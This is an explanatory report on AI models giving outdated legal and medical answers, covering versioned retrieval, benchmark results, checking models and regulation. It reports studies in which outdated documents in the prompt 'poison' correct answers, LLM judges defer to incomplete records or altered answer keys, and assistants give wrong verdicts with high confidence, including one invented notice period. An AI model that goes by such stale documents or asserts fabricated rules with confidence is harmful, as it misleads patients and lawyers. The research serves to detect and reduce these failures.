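"Five-year survival is 16%" gives a patient no way to notice that the figure is 30 years old. An answer should state where the figure comes from, when those patients were diagnosed and what treatment they received. For the woman with melanoma in her lungs, it could read:

Among Americans diagnosed between 2016 and 2022 with melanoma that had already spread, five-year relative survival was 34%. That figure includes people too ill for the newest drugs. In a trial that began in 2013, 52% of fairly fit patients who received nivolumab with ipilimumab were alive after five years. Neither figure fully reflects treatments introduced since then.

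The registry years need careful interpretation because the estimate must combine five years of follow-up for the patients diagnosed first with shorter follow-up for those diagnosed last. The answer should also change if the woman's melanoma was found early and spread later, because the registry groups patients by how far the cancer had spread at diagnosis.

For a legal claim about a diagnosis missed in 2008, the answer should give the older figures instead.

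## Does retrieval or web search supply the right version?

Retrieval is the usual remedy for outdated answers. A model answering a question about 2008 does not have to rely on its training data for that year's law or survival figures, because the old texts usually still exist and retrieval can supply them. This helps only if the software fetches the version that applied on the reference date, which ordinary search does not check.

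### Why ordinary search fetches the wrong version

Most retrieval software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This method is good at distinguishing a rule on company tax from a rule on tenancy but bad at distinguishing two versions of one rule because, as Cymbler and colleagues point out, texts that differ by a single figure have almost the same embedding. The main part of the French tax code has 3,696 articles with an average of 5.69 versions each, and article 81, on tax-exempt income, has 94. All 94 versions have the same article number, so searching for "article 81" does not narrow them down.

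Many tools avoid this clutter by indexing only the current text, so the old version is not there to find. Cymbler and colleagues call the resulting error current-law substitution. They also describe three other errors, which their own test does not cover:

- For a question about present law, the software returns a version that has not yet taken effect.
- For an article "in its version prior to" a certain reform, it returns the current version or an arbitrary old one.
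- For a comparison of the law before and after a reform, it returns only one of the two versions.

Web search also tends to favour new pages, which probably explains its weaker results on older events in the German study. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. Language models ranking the passages by relevance moved those with newer dates up the list. For a question about a 2016 contract, that preference pushes the right version of the statute down.

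### How date-conditioned retrieval works

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes LegalSearch-R1, a system for Chinese law that follows the usual steps. Its database contains every historical version of 16 major statutes, with a start date and an end date for each article.

1. **Find the reference date.** A language model reads the search query and extracts any dates, article numbers and legal keywords. It expands a partial date into a range, so "2024" becomes 1 January to 31 December 2024.
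2. **Filter by validity.** The software discards every version whose period of validity does not overlap with that range.
3. **Rank the remaining texts.** Three searches run side by side: one for exact keywords, one that compares embeddings, and one that uses BM25, a standard formula based on how often a text contains the words of the query.
4. **Pass on the text with its dates.** The model receives the full article and the period in which it was valid.

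The three searches score texts on different scales, so the system combines their rankings instead of their scores:

score(d) = Σ w_c ÷ (K + r_c(d))

Here r_c(d) is the rank of document d in search c, w_c is the weight of that search (3 for keywords, 2 for embeddings and 1 for BM25), and K is 60. Suppose one article ranks first for keywords, tenth for embeddings and fifth for BM25. Its score is 3/61 + 2/70 + 1/65, or 0.0931. A second article ranks fourth, first and first, and scores 3/64 + 2/61 + 1/61, or 0.0961. The second article scores higher even though the first leads the keyword search, which has the largest weight. Setting K to 60 makes the difference between first and fourth place small, so a text that ranks fairly well in all three searches can outscore one that leads in a single search.

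This formula does not use the date, so the ranking cannot remove a wrong version that gets through the first two steps. That can easily happen when a question gives only a year. For example, the German rule on who may order a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver changed on 24 August 2017, so a filter set to "2017" would keep both versions.

### What training on dated questions added

Fan and colleagues observed that search agents, models that decide what to look up, rarely include a date in their queries. They therefore trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 3,584 legal questions, of which 2,104 mention a specific year. The model attempted each question eight times with access to the database and the web. An attempt scored one if the final answer was right and zero otherwise, and training made the choices in the better attempts more likely. Training also gave extra weight to choices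 the model was uncertain about, such as whether to add a date to a search.

The model learned to add dates to its queries without being directly rewarded for it. On the main test it produced 502 queries with a date, compared with 97 to 227 for other agents. The database probably contributed to this difference as well as the training, although Fan and colleagues credit the training alone. They trained the other agents on the same legal questions, and adding a date helps most when the search tool uses it.

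The table separates one task, reciting an article as it stood on a given date, from the six others in the main test. The recitation score measures how much of the official text the answer reproduces in the right order.

| System | Reciting the right version | Average of the six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LegalSearch-R1 | 96.7 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without search | 63.3 | 48.4 |
| DeepPlanner, with web search | 54.0 | 36.7 |
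| Qwen-2.5-7B, without search or training | 36.4 | 33.5 |

Nearly all of LegalSearch-R1's lead over DeepSeek comes from the recitation task, which is close to a look-up for a system that has the text in its database. On the other tasks, training and search helped a small model perform about as well as a much larger one that had neither search nor this training. That result is useful, but it is weaker evidence about dates because several of those tasks depend on much more than the version of a statute.

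In one published example, a couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarised one in 2002 and an audio recording in 2004, the year both died. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, the recording could not override the notarised will. Since 2021, the most recent will prevails. The agent learned from a web search that the rule had changed and then queried the database for "2004 notarized will". Fan and colleagues write that the filter returned the old law instead of the Civil Code, but the log they print also lists an article of the Civil Code, with its 2021 start date. The filter had let through a provision that took effect 17 years after the couple died, and the agent reached the right answer because it took account of the dates attached to the texts.

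### From 3% to 98% on French tax questions

Cymbler and colleagues measured the effect of the law's version more directly with FiscalQA Pro, a set of 209 questions about amounts and rates in 33 articles of the French tax code. An answer counted as fully correct only if it cited the right article and gave the right figure for the date.

| What the model received | Fully correct, average of 11 models | Right version among the texts |
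|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed book) | 3.0% | |
| The right article in today's version | 2.7% | 0% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% | 100% |
| The results of a search in the versioned archive | 98.3% | 99% |

The first two percentages are a poor guide to performance on tax questions in general. Before the test, the researchers put every candidate question to all the models four times and dropped it if any model gave the right figure. The closed-book score is therefore low by design, and the remaining correct answers come largely from chance variation between runs. The researchers also dropped questions whose answer still appears in the current article. For 208 of the 209 that remained, the current article does not contain the right figure, so a system that supplies that article could hardly succeed. A random sample of a tax adviser's questions would give much higher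 scores in both rows.

The last two rows are more informative. The search first looks for the article, using an index with three versions of each one (the earliest, a middle one and the latest). It passes the five best articles to a second program, which picks the version of each that was valid on the date in the question. The versions' similar wording is no longer a problem because the search doesn't have to distinguish between them. The full search lowered scores by only 0.8 percentage points compared with giving the model the right article. It missed the right version for just two questions, both about the same article. All eleven models scored between 95% and 99.5%, so the choice of model made little difference once they had the right text.

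The conditions were favourable, though. The wording of 175 of the 209 questions reveals the article number, each question states one date, and the answer is a figure that the model can copy. On the German questions, which require legal reasoning, the best models reached the right outcome only about 80% of the time with date-filtered retrieval. The search software is proprietary, so other researchers can check the published answers but cannot rerun the search.

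### What the wrong text costs in decided cases

The best evidence on cases that weren't selected for being impossible under current law comes from Thailand. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on 1,670 decided cases. Three language models graded each answer from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use, and the researchers took the median grade. They gave each model the sections of law the court had relied on, once as they stood on the day of the decision and once as they stood in September 2026. In a second experiment, the models had to find the sections themselves, using a search tool that covered either current law or the law in force on the day of the decision.

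| Cases | Number | Points gained from the right version, sections supplied | Points gained from the right version, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cited section has changed | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| A cited section was amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| – the rule changed | 428 | 0.45 | |
| – only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 | |
| A cited section was repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

A small edit can change a rule. Section 116 of the Thai Bankruptcy Act once protected good-faith buyers against "the two preceding sections". Since 1999 it has protected them only against section 115, and in one of the cases, whether a buyer keeps the protection depends on that cross-reference. Repeal does the most harm because the current statute book contains no replacement for the missing section.

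These losses are modest on a ten-point scale and very different from the French results. Each French question depends on a figure that has since changed, while a Thai case usually depends on several sections, most of them unchanged, and the wrong text seldom reverses the verdict. In the amended cases, the models agreed with the court 57.6% of the time with the current text and 59.2% with the correct version. Most of the loss came from weaker reasoning behind verdicts that matched the court's. A test that checks only whether the model cites the right section numbers would detect little of this loss, since citation scores fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 even where the rule had changed.

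Search recovered only part of the loss because it found the court's sections only 40% of the time in the index of current law and 48% of the time in the historical index. A date filter cannot help when the search misses the provision altogether. The filter also used the date of the decision. Some of the repealed provisions were no longer in force by then and applied only because the events happened earlier, so the filter may have removed the text the court applied.

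The stronger models in this experiment lost the most from the wrong text, up to 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as models improve. This is plausible because a better model bases more of its answer on the text it receives, but they did not run the comparison on the leading commercial models, which may lose less because they have memorized more. On a subset of 500 of the 1,670 cases, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory, 7.78 with a search tool for the law in force, and 8.04 when given the court's sections. Its 7.78 was the highest score with search among the 33 models tested. The search tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six, four of which never used it.

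The researchers advise developers to keep repealed law in the index and to filter by date in the search software, instead of asking the model to do it.

### Questions with an implied date or several dates

A filter needs a date, which the software often has to work out. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, built a benchmark of 3,050 questions from 644 documents of Bangladeshi customs law. These suit the purpose because duties change often and nearly all the documents give dates in both the Bangla and the Gregorian calendar. Some questions imply the reference date by giving a starting date and an interval, such as "three years later", so the model has to calculate it before choosing a version. Accuracy on implied dates reached 59.7% among the nine models tested.

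The models did much worse, with only 26.7% accuracy, when the prompt included a confident statement based on the wrong version and they had to ignore it and answer from the version in force. There were just 116 such questions, so that figure could be off by about eight points either way. The scoring was also strict. If the reference answer contained one date and the model got it wrong, the answer scored zero, even if the rate of duty was right. Still, the gap between the two results suggests that models are better at finding an applicable version than at rejecting a wrong one.

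Questions that involve several dates are harder still. A 2023 lawsuit over a 2016 guarantee may call for the contract law of 2016 and the procedural rules of 2023, so the software needs a separate date for each provision. LegalSearch-R1 extracts every date it finds, which would keep versions from both years and leave the model to choose between them. Neither the French nor the Thai experiment tested such questions, since every French question has one date and the Thai researchers supplied the date of the decision.

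Sometimes people disagree about how long a provision was valid. South Korea's official database shows every past transitional provision below the current text, including those that have expired. Bae recounts a dispute over whether an old transitional provision in a tax act survived when parliament rewrote the whole act. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that it did, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court found that reading unconstitutional. Anyone entering an end date for the provision in 2009 would have had to take a side in this dispute.

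### When an outdated document gets through

No filter will catch every outdated document, so it also matters how a model responds to one. Doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but guidelines have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. A model may know about the change and still receive an old page that recommends the drugs. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They counted an answer as "poisoned" if the model was right without any document and wrong after receiving an outdated one.

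An outdated document in the prompt turned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with what they had learned in training, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. With that instruction, the larger Llama model's rate on medical questions was 91%. In a separate test, probably with the same instruction, one outdated document turned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers into wrong ones.

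The higher figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions, because the prompt told them to follow the document. These figures should still concern developers, since many retrieval tools instruct the model to rely on the supplied sources to stop it from inventing things. The lower figures are a fairer measure of the models' own judgement, but they come from only 51 and 53 answers. Each document was also a single sentence stating a year and a recommendation, whereas a real guideline contains more clues to its age and more text that sounds authoritative.

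Telling the model when old advice stopped applying may partly remedy the problem. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the document was valid in one case and outdated in the other. Given only the dates, the models changed their answers little. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 pairs. Llama-70B did so in 47 pairs when a sentence gave this information and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

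Giving the model the dates when each version was in force makes the task much easier, because the model only has to compare two dates. A versioned database already contains this information, and passing it on takes no extra work. A publication date alone is a poor substitute because it shows when a text appeared but not whether a later version has replaced it.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep old documents out by ranking newer ones higher. With accurate dates, this reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It helped little when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking. The method also assumes that the question concerns the present. For an auditor reviewing treatment from 2019, a preference for new documents would make the results worse.

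### Who keeps the old versions?

Retrieving the right version of a statute depends on an archive that someone has to produce. Parliaments usually amend a statute through instructions, such as "replace 28% with 25%". Applying these to the existing text is called consolidation. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) explains that the French official journal never publishes the consolidated text, which has no legal value of its own. Staff at the state's legal information office apply each amendment by hand.

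Language models could apply amendments to statutes faster, but they make mistakes that are hard to spot. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 908 pairs of German laws and amendments. The models' output was 93% to 99% similar to the correct text, but a text that similar can still be wrong in substance, because two versions of a tax article may differ by a single number. After one amendment, 50.3% of the texts matched exactly, and after a chain of amendments only 20.5% did. Errors accumulate because each new version starts from the previous one. If every step succeeds half the time, a quarter of the texts are still exact after two steps and an eighth after three. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a missing comma, and newer models would probably do better.

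*Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (2025) describes a small model trained to apply amendments. The 2023 French project instead translates each amendment into a short computer program that edits the text. This seems safer because the program changes only specified passages, while a model that regenerates the whole article can alter any part of it.

Developers can avoid retrieving the wrong version of a law where the government publishes dated versions. France's Légifrance supplies the full history of each article, with start and end dates, through a public interface. South Korea's National Law Information Center publishes every historical version with its effective date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada publish statutes as they stood at a given time, and Cymbler and colleagues add Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg. In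 the United States, the electronic Code of Federal Regulations shows regulations as of any date since January 2017, and the government also publishes past editions of the US Code. The availability of dated versions varies more for state law.

Cymbler and colleagues list Germany's official website as a versioned source, but researchers who needed old German statutes for their test questions found no public, authoritative and machine-readable archive of them. They instead used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial texts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues assembled 394,943 dated texts for Thailand but have not released the collection.

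Official dates also need checking. The French data contains 20 versions with placeholder dates such as 22 February 2222. One article has a start date in 1938, more than 40 years before the code that contains it existed, because the date comes from an earlier law. Some versions never took effect because parliament changed them first. A filter that applied every date without checking it could return one of these versions.

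### Guidelines lack a common archive

Medicine has nothing comparable for guidelines. Each society publishes its own editions, often as journal articles, and usually gives a publication date but no end date. Guan and colleagues had to use a language model to work out which guideline replaced which. Search tools gave mixed results on their questions. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to save the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals, automatic capture worked for 39. The other 48 blocked the software or were unavailable. For the other three fields, they stored two snapshots for every item.

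Some other medical sources have better archives. Cochrane keeps earlier versions of its reviews, and DailyMed, the US government's database of drug labels, keeps past labels. These records help show what doctors could have known on a given date, but not what a particular medical society recommended.

A developer can approximate a validity filter by choosing the latest guideline edition that the relevant society had issued by the day of treatment. This fails if the society withdrew a recommendation between editions, or if the software uses the date a page was last updated as the date of the guideline. The old edition may also be behind a paywall or gone from the society's website. A hospital that may later have to explain a treatment decision should therefore save a dated copy of every guideline it loads into its tool.

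## Can a checking model or a professional catch an out-of-date answer?

Some outdated answers will get past any archive and date filter. The remaining checks are a second model, which researchers call an LLM judge, that reviews each answer before the user sees it, and the lawyer or doctor who reads it.

### When the amendment record has gaps

Developers often give a checking model an amendment record, a list of which document replaced which and when. Such records are rarely complete, and even commercial citators miss some overrulings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when a replacement is missing from the record.

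They used internet standards called RFCs, whose publisher keeps an exact index of replacements. Each test question asks which standard covers a subject on a given date, and comes with an answer that cites one standard. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote four versions:

- A fault cites the old standard for a date after its replacement.
- A control cites the new standard for the same date.
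- A date control cites the old standard for a date before the new one existed, so the answer is right.
- A decoy cites a different old standard, which a newer one has amended but not replaced. This answer is also right.

Each of the four judges saw the title, date and abstract of both standards, but the abstracts left out any sentence revealing that one standard had replaced the other. A fault counted as caught only if the judge named replacement as the reason. When given a correct line from the record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup in the record would catch all of them.

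The researchers then randomly deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed those old standards as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught with each way of presenting the record.

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
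| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges had the same two texts in every column, so adding the record made them worse at catching faults. They missed 77 faults under the "in force" label and made no comment on 75 of them. The statement "no replacement recorded" was true but barely helped. A second random deletion produced the same pattern, although half of the replacements it removed had also been removed the first time.

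Trusting the record was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps, and doing so also prevented mistakes. Using the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of the 48 decoys and Gemini 3.1 Pro six. With the record, which listed the decoys correctly, they flagged none. When the warning was added, they again flagged eight and six, respectively. It seems to have led these two judges to go back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

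A developer could get much the same result by running the two checks separately. The lookup would catch the 24 faults still in the record, and Gemini or GPT-5.5, reading only the texts, would catch 23 of the other 24. A person would have to sort out the same six or eight false alarms.

The judges failed to report faults partly because of the reply format. When Shah and colleagues let them report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, and the other judges for at most three.

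In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the best judges, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, which cited old standards for dates when they were still in force. A judge like this would reject a correct answer about the tax rate for 2018. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to five.

The test used internet standards, so applying its results to law and medicine is an inference, and it was in some ways easier than checking legal or clinical answers. A new internet standard usually repeats its predecessor's title and much of its abstract. In the 15 pairs with different titles, Claude caught only seven faults from the texts and Gemma two. A new edition of a guideline often resembles the old one, but an opinion that overrules a precedent may look nothing like it. The test also covered only the replacement of whole documents,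 while legislatures usually amend a statute section by section.

Most importantly, the researchers gave the judge the newer document. In the pilot, Gemini identified 22 of 24 replacements when it had both texts but 11 when it had only the citation. A judge in a legal tool would have to find the newer text first, perhaps by searching the same incomplete archive as the model it is checking.

### When the grader shares the bias

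Researchers also use models to grade benchmark answers. Cymbler and colleagues argue that this is circular for questions whose answers depend on the date. If the grading model also associates French corporate tax with today's 25%, it may accept that figure for 2018. They therefore used ordinary software to check the article number and the figure in each answer. That works for tax rates, but such software cannot grade a legal argument or a treatment plan.

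A judge model can grade incorrectly even when it has an answer key and only has to compare two answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in the key with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade against the altered key. The judges often rejected answers that matched the altered key, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When the new answers were random, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%.

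The researchers conclude that larger models are no safer, but reasoning models did better in their tests. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every dataset. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49 points and the reasoning version lost 14. Judges also followed the altered key more closely when the question concerned a fast-changing fact or the false answer was plausible. A superseded rule is at least plausible, so the worst figures probably overstate the risk for dated questions.

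*Task Matters* (2025) is more pessimistic and suggests that stronger models may make the bias worse. But its comparison with human graders covered only 50 examples, and its argument about GPT-5.2 relies on a task other than grading.

Several studies report good agreement between model judges and people. Ahmed and colleagues found that their judge matched the final human labels for 92.5% of 200 answers. The two human labellers had at first agreed on only 76%, and a third person settled the rest. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on Korean statutes, the judge agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time. Many of its errors came from being too strict with answers that gave more detail than the answer key.

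An answer key that covers both the current and the outdated version probably helps a judge model, because the model then needs little knowledge of its own. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge model both the current and the superseded answer, so it only had to decide which one a response matched. A sample answer from Prior and colleagues gives the version of the German statute that applies and the result the other version would have led to.

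Prior and colleagues' judge agreed least with the expert on the kinds of answers most likely to be outdated. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.59 to 0.64 on closed-book and web-search answers, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 on answers written with date-conditioned retrieval. This comparison covers only 48 questions, and the closed-book and web-search answers were weaker and may have been harder to grade. An overall agreement rate can hide such differences, so studies should report agreement on outdated answers separately. None of these rates applies when a judge reviews an answer to a lawyer's or doctor's new question, because no answer key exists for that question.

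### Do models signal that they may be out of date?

Checking would take less work if models flagged the answers most likely to be outdated. ChatGPT-5.1, answering closed book, refused none of the German questions about recent amendments, although its instructions allowed it to. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three assistants for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 in 60 scenarios from Indian contract law. Ten of these concerned a 2018 reform that made it easier to force a party to carry out a contract.

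| Assistant | Right, reform | Right, other scenarios | Errors given a confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 of 10 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 6 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 5 of 10 | 36 of 50 | 19 of 19 |

Meta AI gave a confidence of at least 9 every time it was wrong. The prompt encouraged this by telling the assistants to answer as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. Ten scenarios are too few to measure the effect of the reform. Not every error involved an outdated rule. In one scenario, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, when the amended law requires 30 days' notice.

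Better confidence scores might not help much. A model can have high confidence in an outdated answer because that answer was correct for years. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether a fact had changed since the training cutoff, using six small open models and facts such as who leads a government or coaches a team. Methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or likely errors had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, about the same as guessing.

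A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations did much better, at 0.80 to 0.93. The model cannot have learned about events after its cutoff, so the classifier may be detecting which facts were due to change. In a simulation where users could check only 20% of the answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a standard measure of uncertainty. Nobody has shown that this method works for statutes or guidelines, which do not have regular terms as public offices do. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not have.

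A general disclaimer is easy to add but less useful, because a lawyer cannot tell from it which answers to check. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer, accepts an approximate answer with a note about the training cutoff, so a model could satisfy that rule by attaching the same note to every answer. The date in the note may also be wrong, since *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models can misstate their own cutoff and that several have more than one partial cutoff.

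Doctors seem to act on warnings about a particular answer. In a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about six points.

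The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The ratings were averages from three models from different developers. If all three had learned the same superseded guideline, they would probably give outdated advice a green light, and the doctor might then trust it more.

### What professionals miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, and training does not remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received ChatGPT-4o recommendations with errors in three of six cases scored 14 points lower than those who received error-free ones. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference,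 scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

Experience only partly helps professionals catch wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

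Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). This rate understates their susceptibility because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong. Time pressure did not change the rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

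Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the problem of outdated advice. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

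In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When the physician saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. An outdated recommendation would usually fall into the second group, because the old guideline contains it.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so a physician already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources less critically. Still, the large difference suggests that adding citations could make outdated advice more persuasive unless they also show whether the source is still valid.

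Research on lawyers has focused on how they work and how fast. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI summaries and highlighting affected the efficiency of 206 law students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study in which about 100 students applied sources to a client's problem and revised a memo. Li, Liu and Guo (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers about how they verify facts. None of these studies set out to test whether lawyers notice outdated law.

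John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about their checking habits. Students who had come across several invented citations rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. This pattern fits the concern that people will check less as models invent fewer cases, though the sample was not random and students may overstate how much they check. The survey asked about looking up citations, which may not reveal that a case has been overruled.

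Thorough checking takes time. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. *From Process to Evidence* points out that lawyers have no measurements of where a given tool tends to fail on a given task. They must therefore either check everything, which uses up the time the tool saved, or accept a risk of unknown size. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

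None of the errors in these experiments is described as advice that was once correct, so it is unknown how often professionals miss outdated answers. To measure this, researchers could adapt Shah and colleagues' matched questions, showing lawyers or doctors the same answer with two reference dates, only one of which makes it right. A participant who accepts the answer both times is not checking the date. Rejecting it both times may only reflect a distrust of old sources.

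## What do regulators and professional rules require now?

Most current rules rely on lawyers and doctors to catch outdated answers. None of the main regimes in the United States, the European Union and England expressly requires a developer to show that a tool's answers are correct for the relevant date. Several impose broader duties that cover part of the problem.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who carries the burden | What it asks about dates |
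|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Recommendations | Developer | Show the date or version of a guideline |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding since 2021 | Developer | Keep the clinical evaluation up to date |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Binding from August 2028 | Developer, and partly the hospital | Stay accurate over the system's life |
| EU AI Act, tools for judges | Binding from December 2027 | Developer, and partly the court | The same |
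| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory in the English NHS | Developer and NHS body | Nothing specific |
| US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 | Binding | Lawyer who signs, and the firm | Base arguments on "existing law" |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advice | Lawyer | Verify as much as the task requires |
| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | Advice | Judge | Check against maintained sources |

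### When American software is not a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate clinical software only if the software is a medical device. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from that definition. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists the four statutory conditions, all of which the software must meet to be exempt:

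- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

These conditions are binding law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not. A tool that answers doctors' questions from published guidelines can meet all four. Its developer then needs no clearance and does not have to show the FDA that the tool's answers are accurate as of any date.

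For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify their sources to the doctor, for example "clinical practice guidelines with the date or version". In a footnote to an example about prescription drugs, it adds that developers should keep the information up to date and give users a way to reach the current source. Ignoring this advice is not an offence in itself, but the FDA may then conclude that doctors cannot review the recommendations, which would make the product a device on sale without clearance.

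Even when the screen shows a guideline's date, the doctor still has to check for a newer edition, and the experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that doctors may not check once they see a supporting source. The FDA discusses automation bias in the guidance, but its main response is to keep software for urgent decisions under device regulation, which does not stop a doctor with plenty of time from trusting an old guideline.

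The guidance also barely addresses the age of data. It recommends describing the data behind a tool so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their patients. Its examples of what to describe include subgroups, diseases, collection sites, sex and ethnicity, but not the years of treatment. This matters for prognosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single answer, and one of its examples is software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. Such a tool could rely on published survival figures that predate a better treatment and still resemble the example.

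Software that makes recommendations to patients remains a device. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because device status depends on the use the maker intends, and makers usually disclaim medical use.

The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a minor correction, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions. A developer who saved the first version therefore has an outdated copy.

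Another American rule, from the Department of Health and Human Services, dealt with dates more directly. From January 2025, it required developers of certified patient-record software to let users see the release and revision dates of the guidelines behind the software's decision support. Developers also had to describe how often they updated and revalidated predictive tools. In December 2025, the department proposed removing what it called AI "model card" requirements, so a hospital that relies on these disclosures should check which still apply.

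### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

If software is a device, the developer must usually show before the first sale that it is safe and effective or that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, depending on the risk. A significant change normally requires another submission, so the approved version of a tool that applies guidelines could keep giving superseded advice while the FDA reviews the update.

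Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a plan for future changes to a device together with the device itself. The developer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. In guidance from December 2024, the agency recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

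For example, the plan for a heart failure tool could commit the developer to updating the tool after each new edition of a named guideline, testing it on every changed recommendation, and releasing the update only if it reaches a set score. The FDA might find this too open-ended, since nobody knows what the next edition will contain and the agency's guidance favours specific changes that the developer can verify. The law also doesn't require developers to propose a plan. Authorising a plan removes a delay in updating the tool but doesn't set a deadline for the update.

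### European device law

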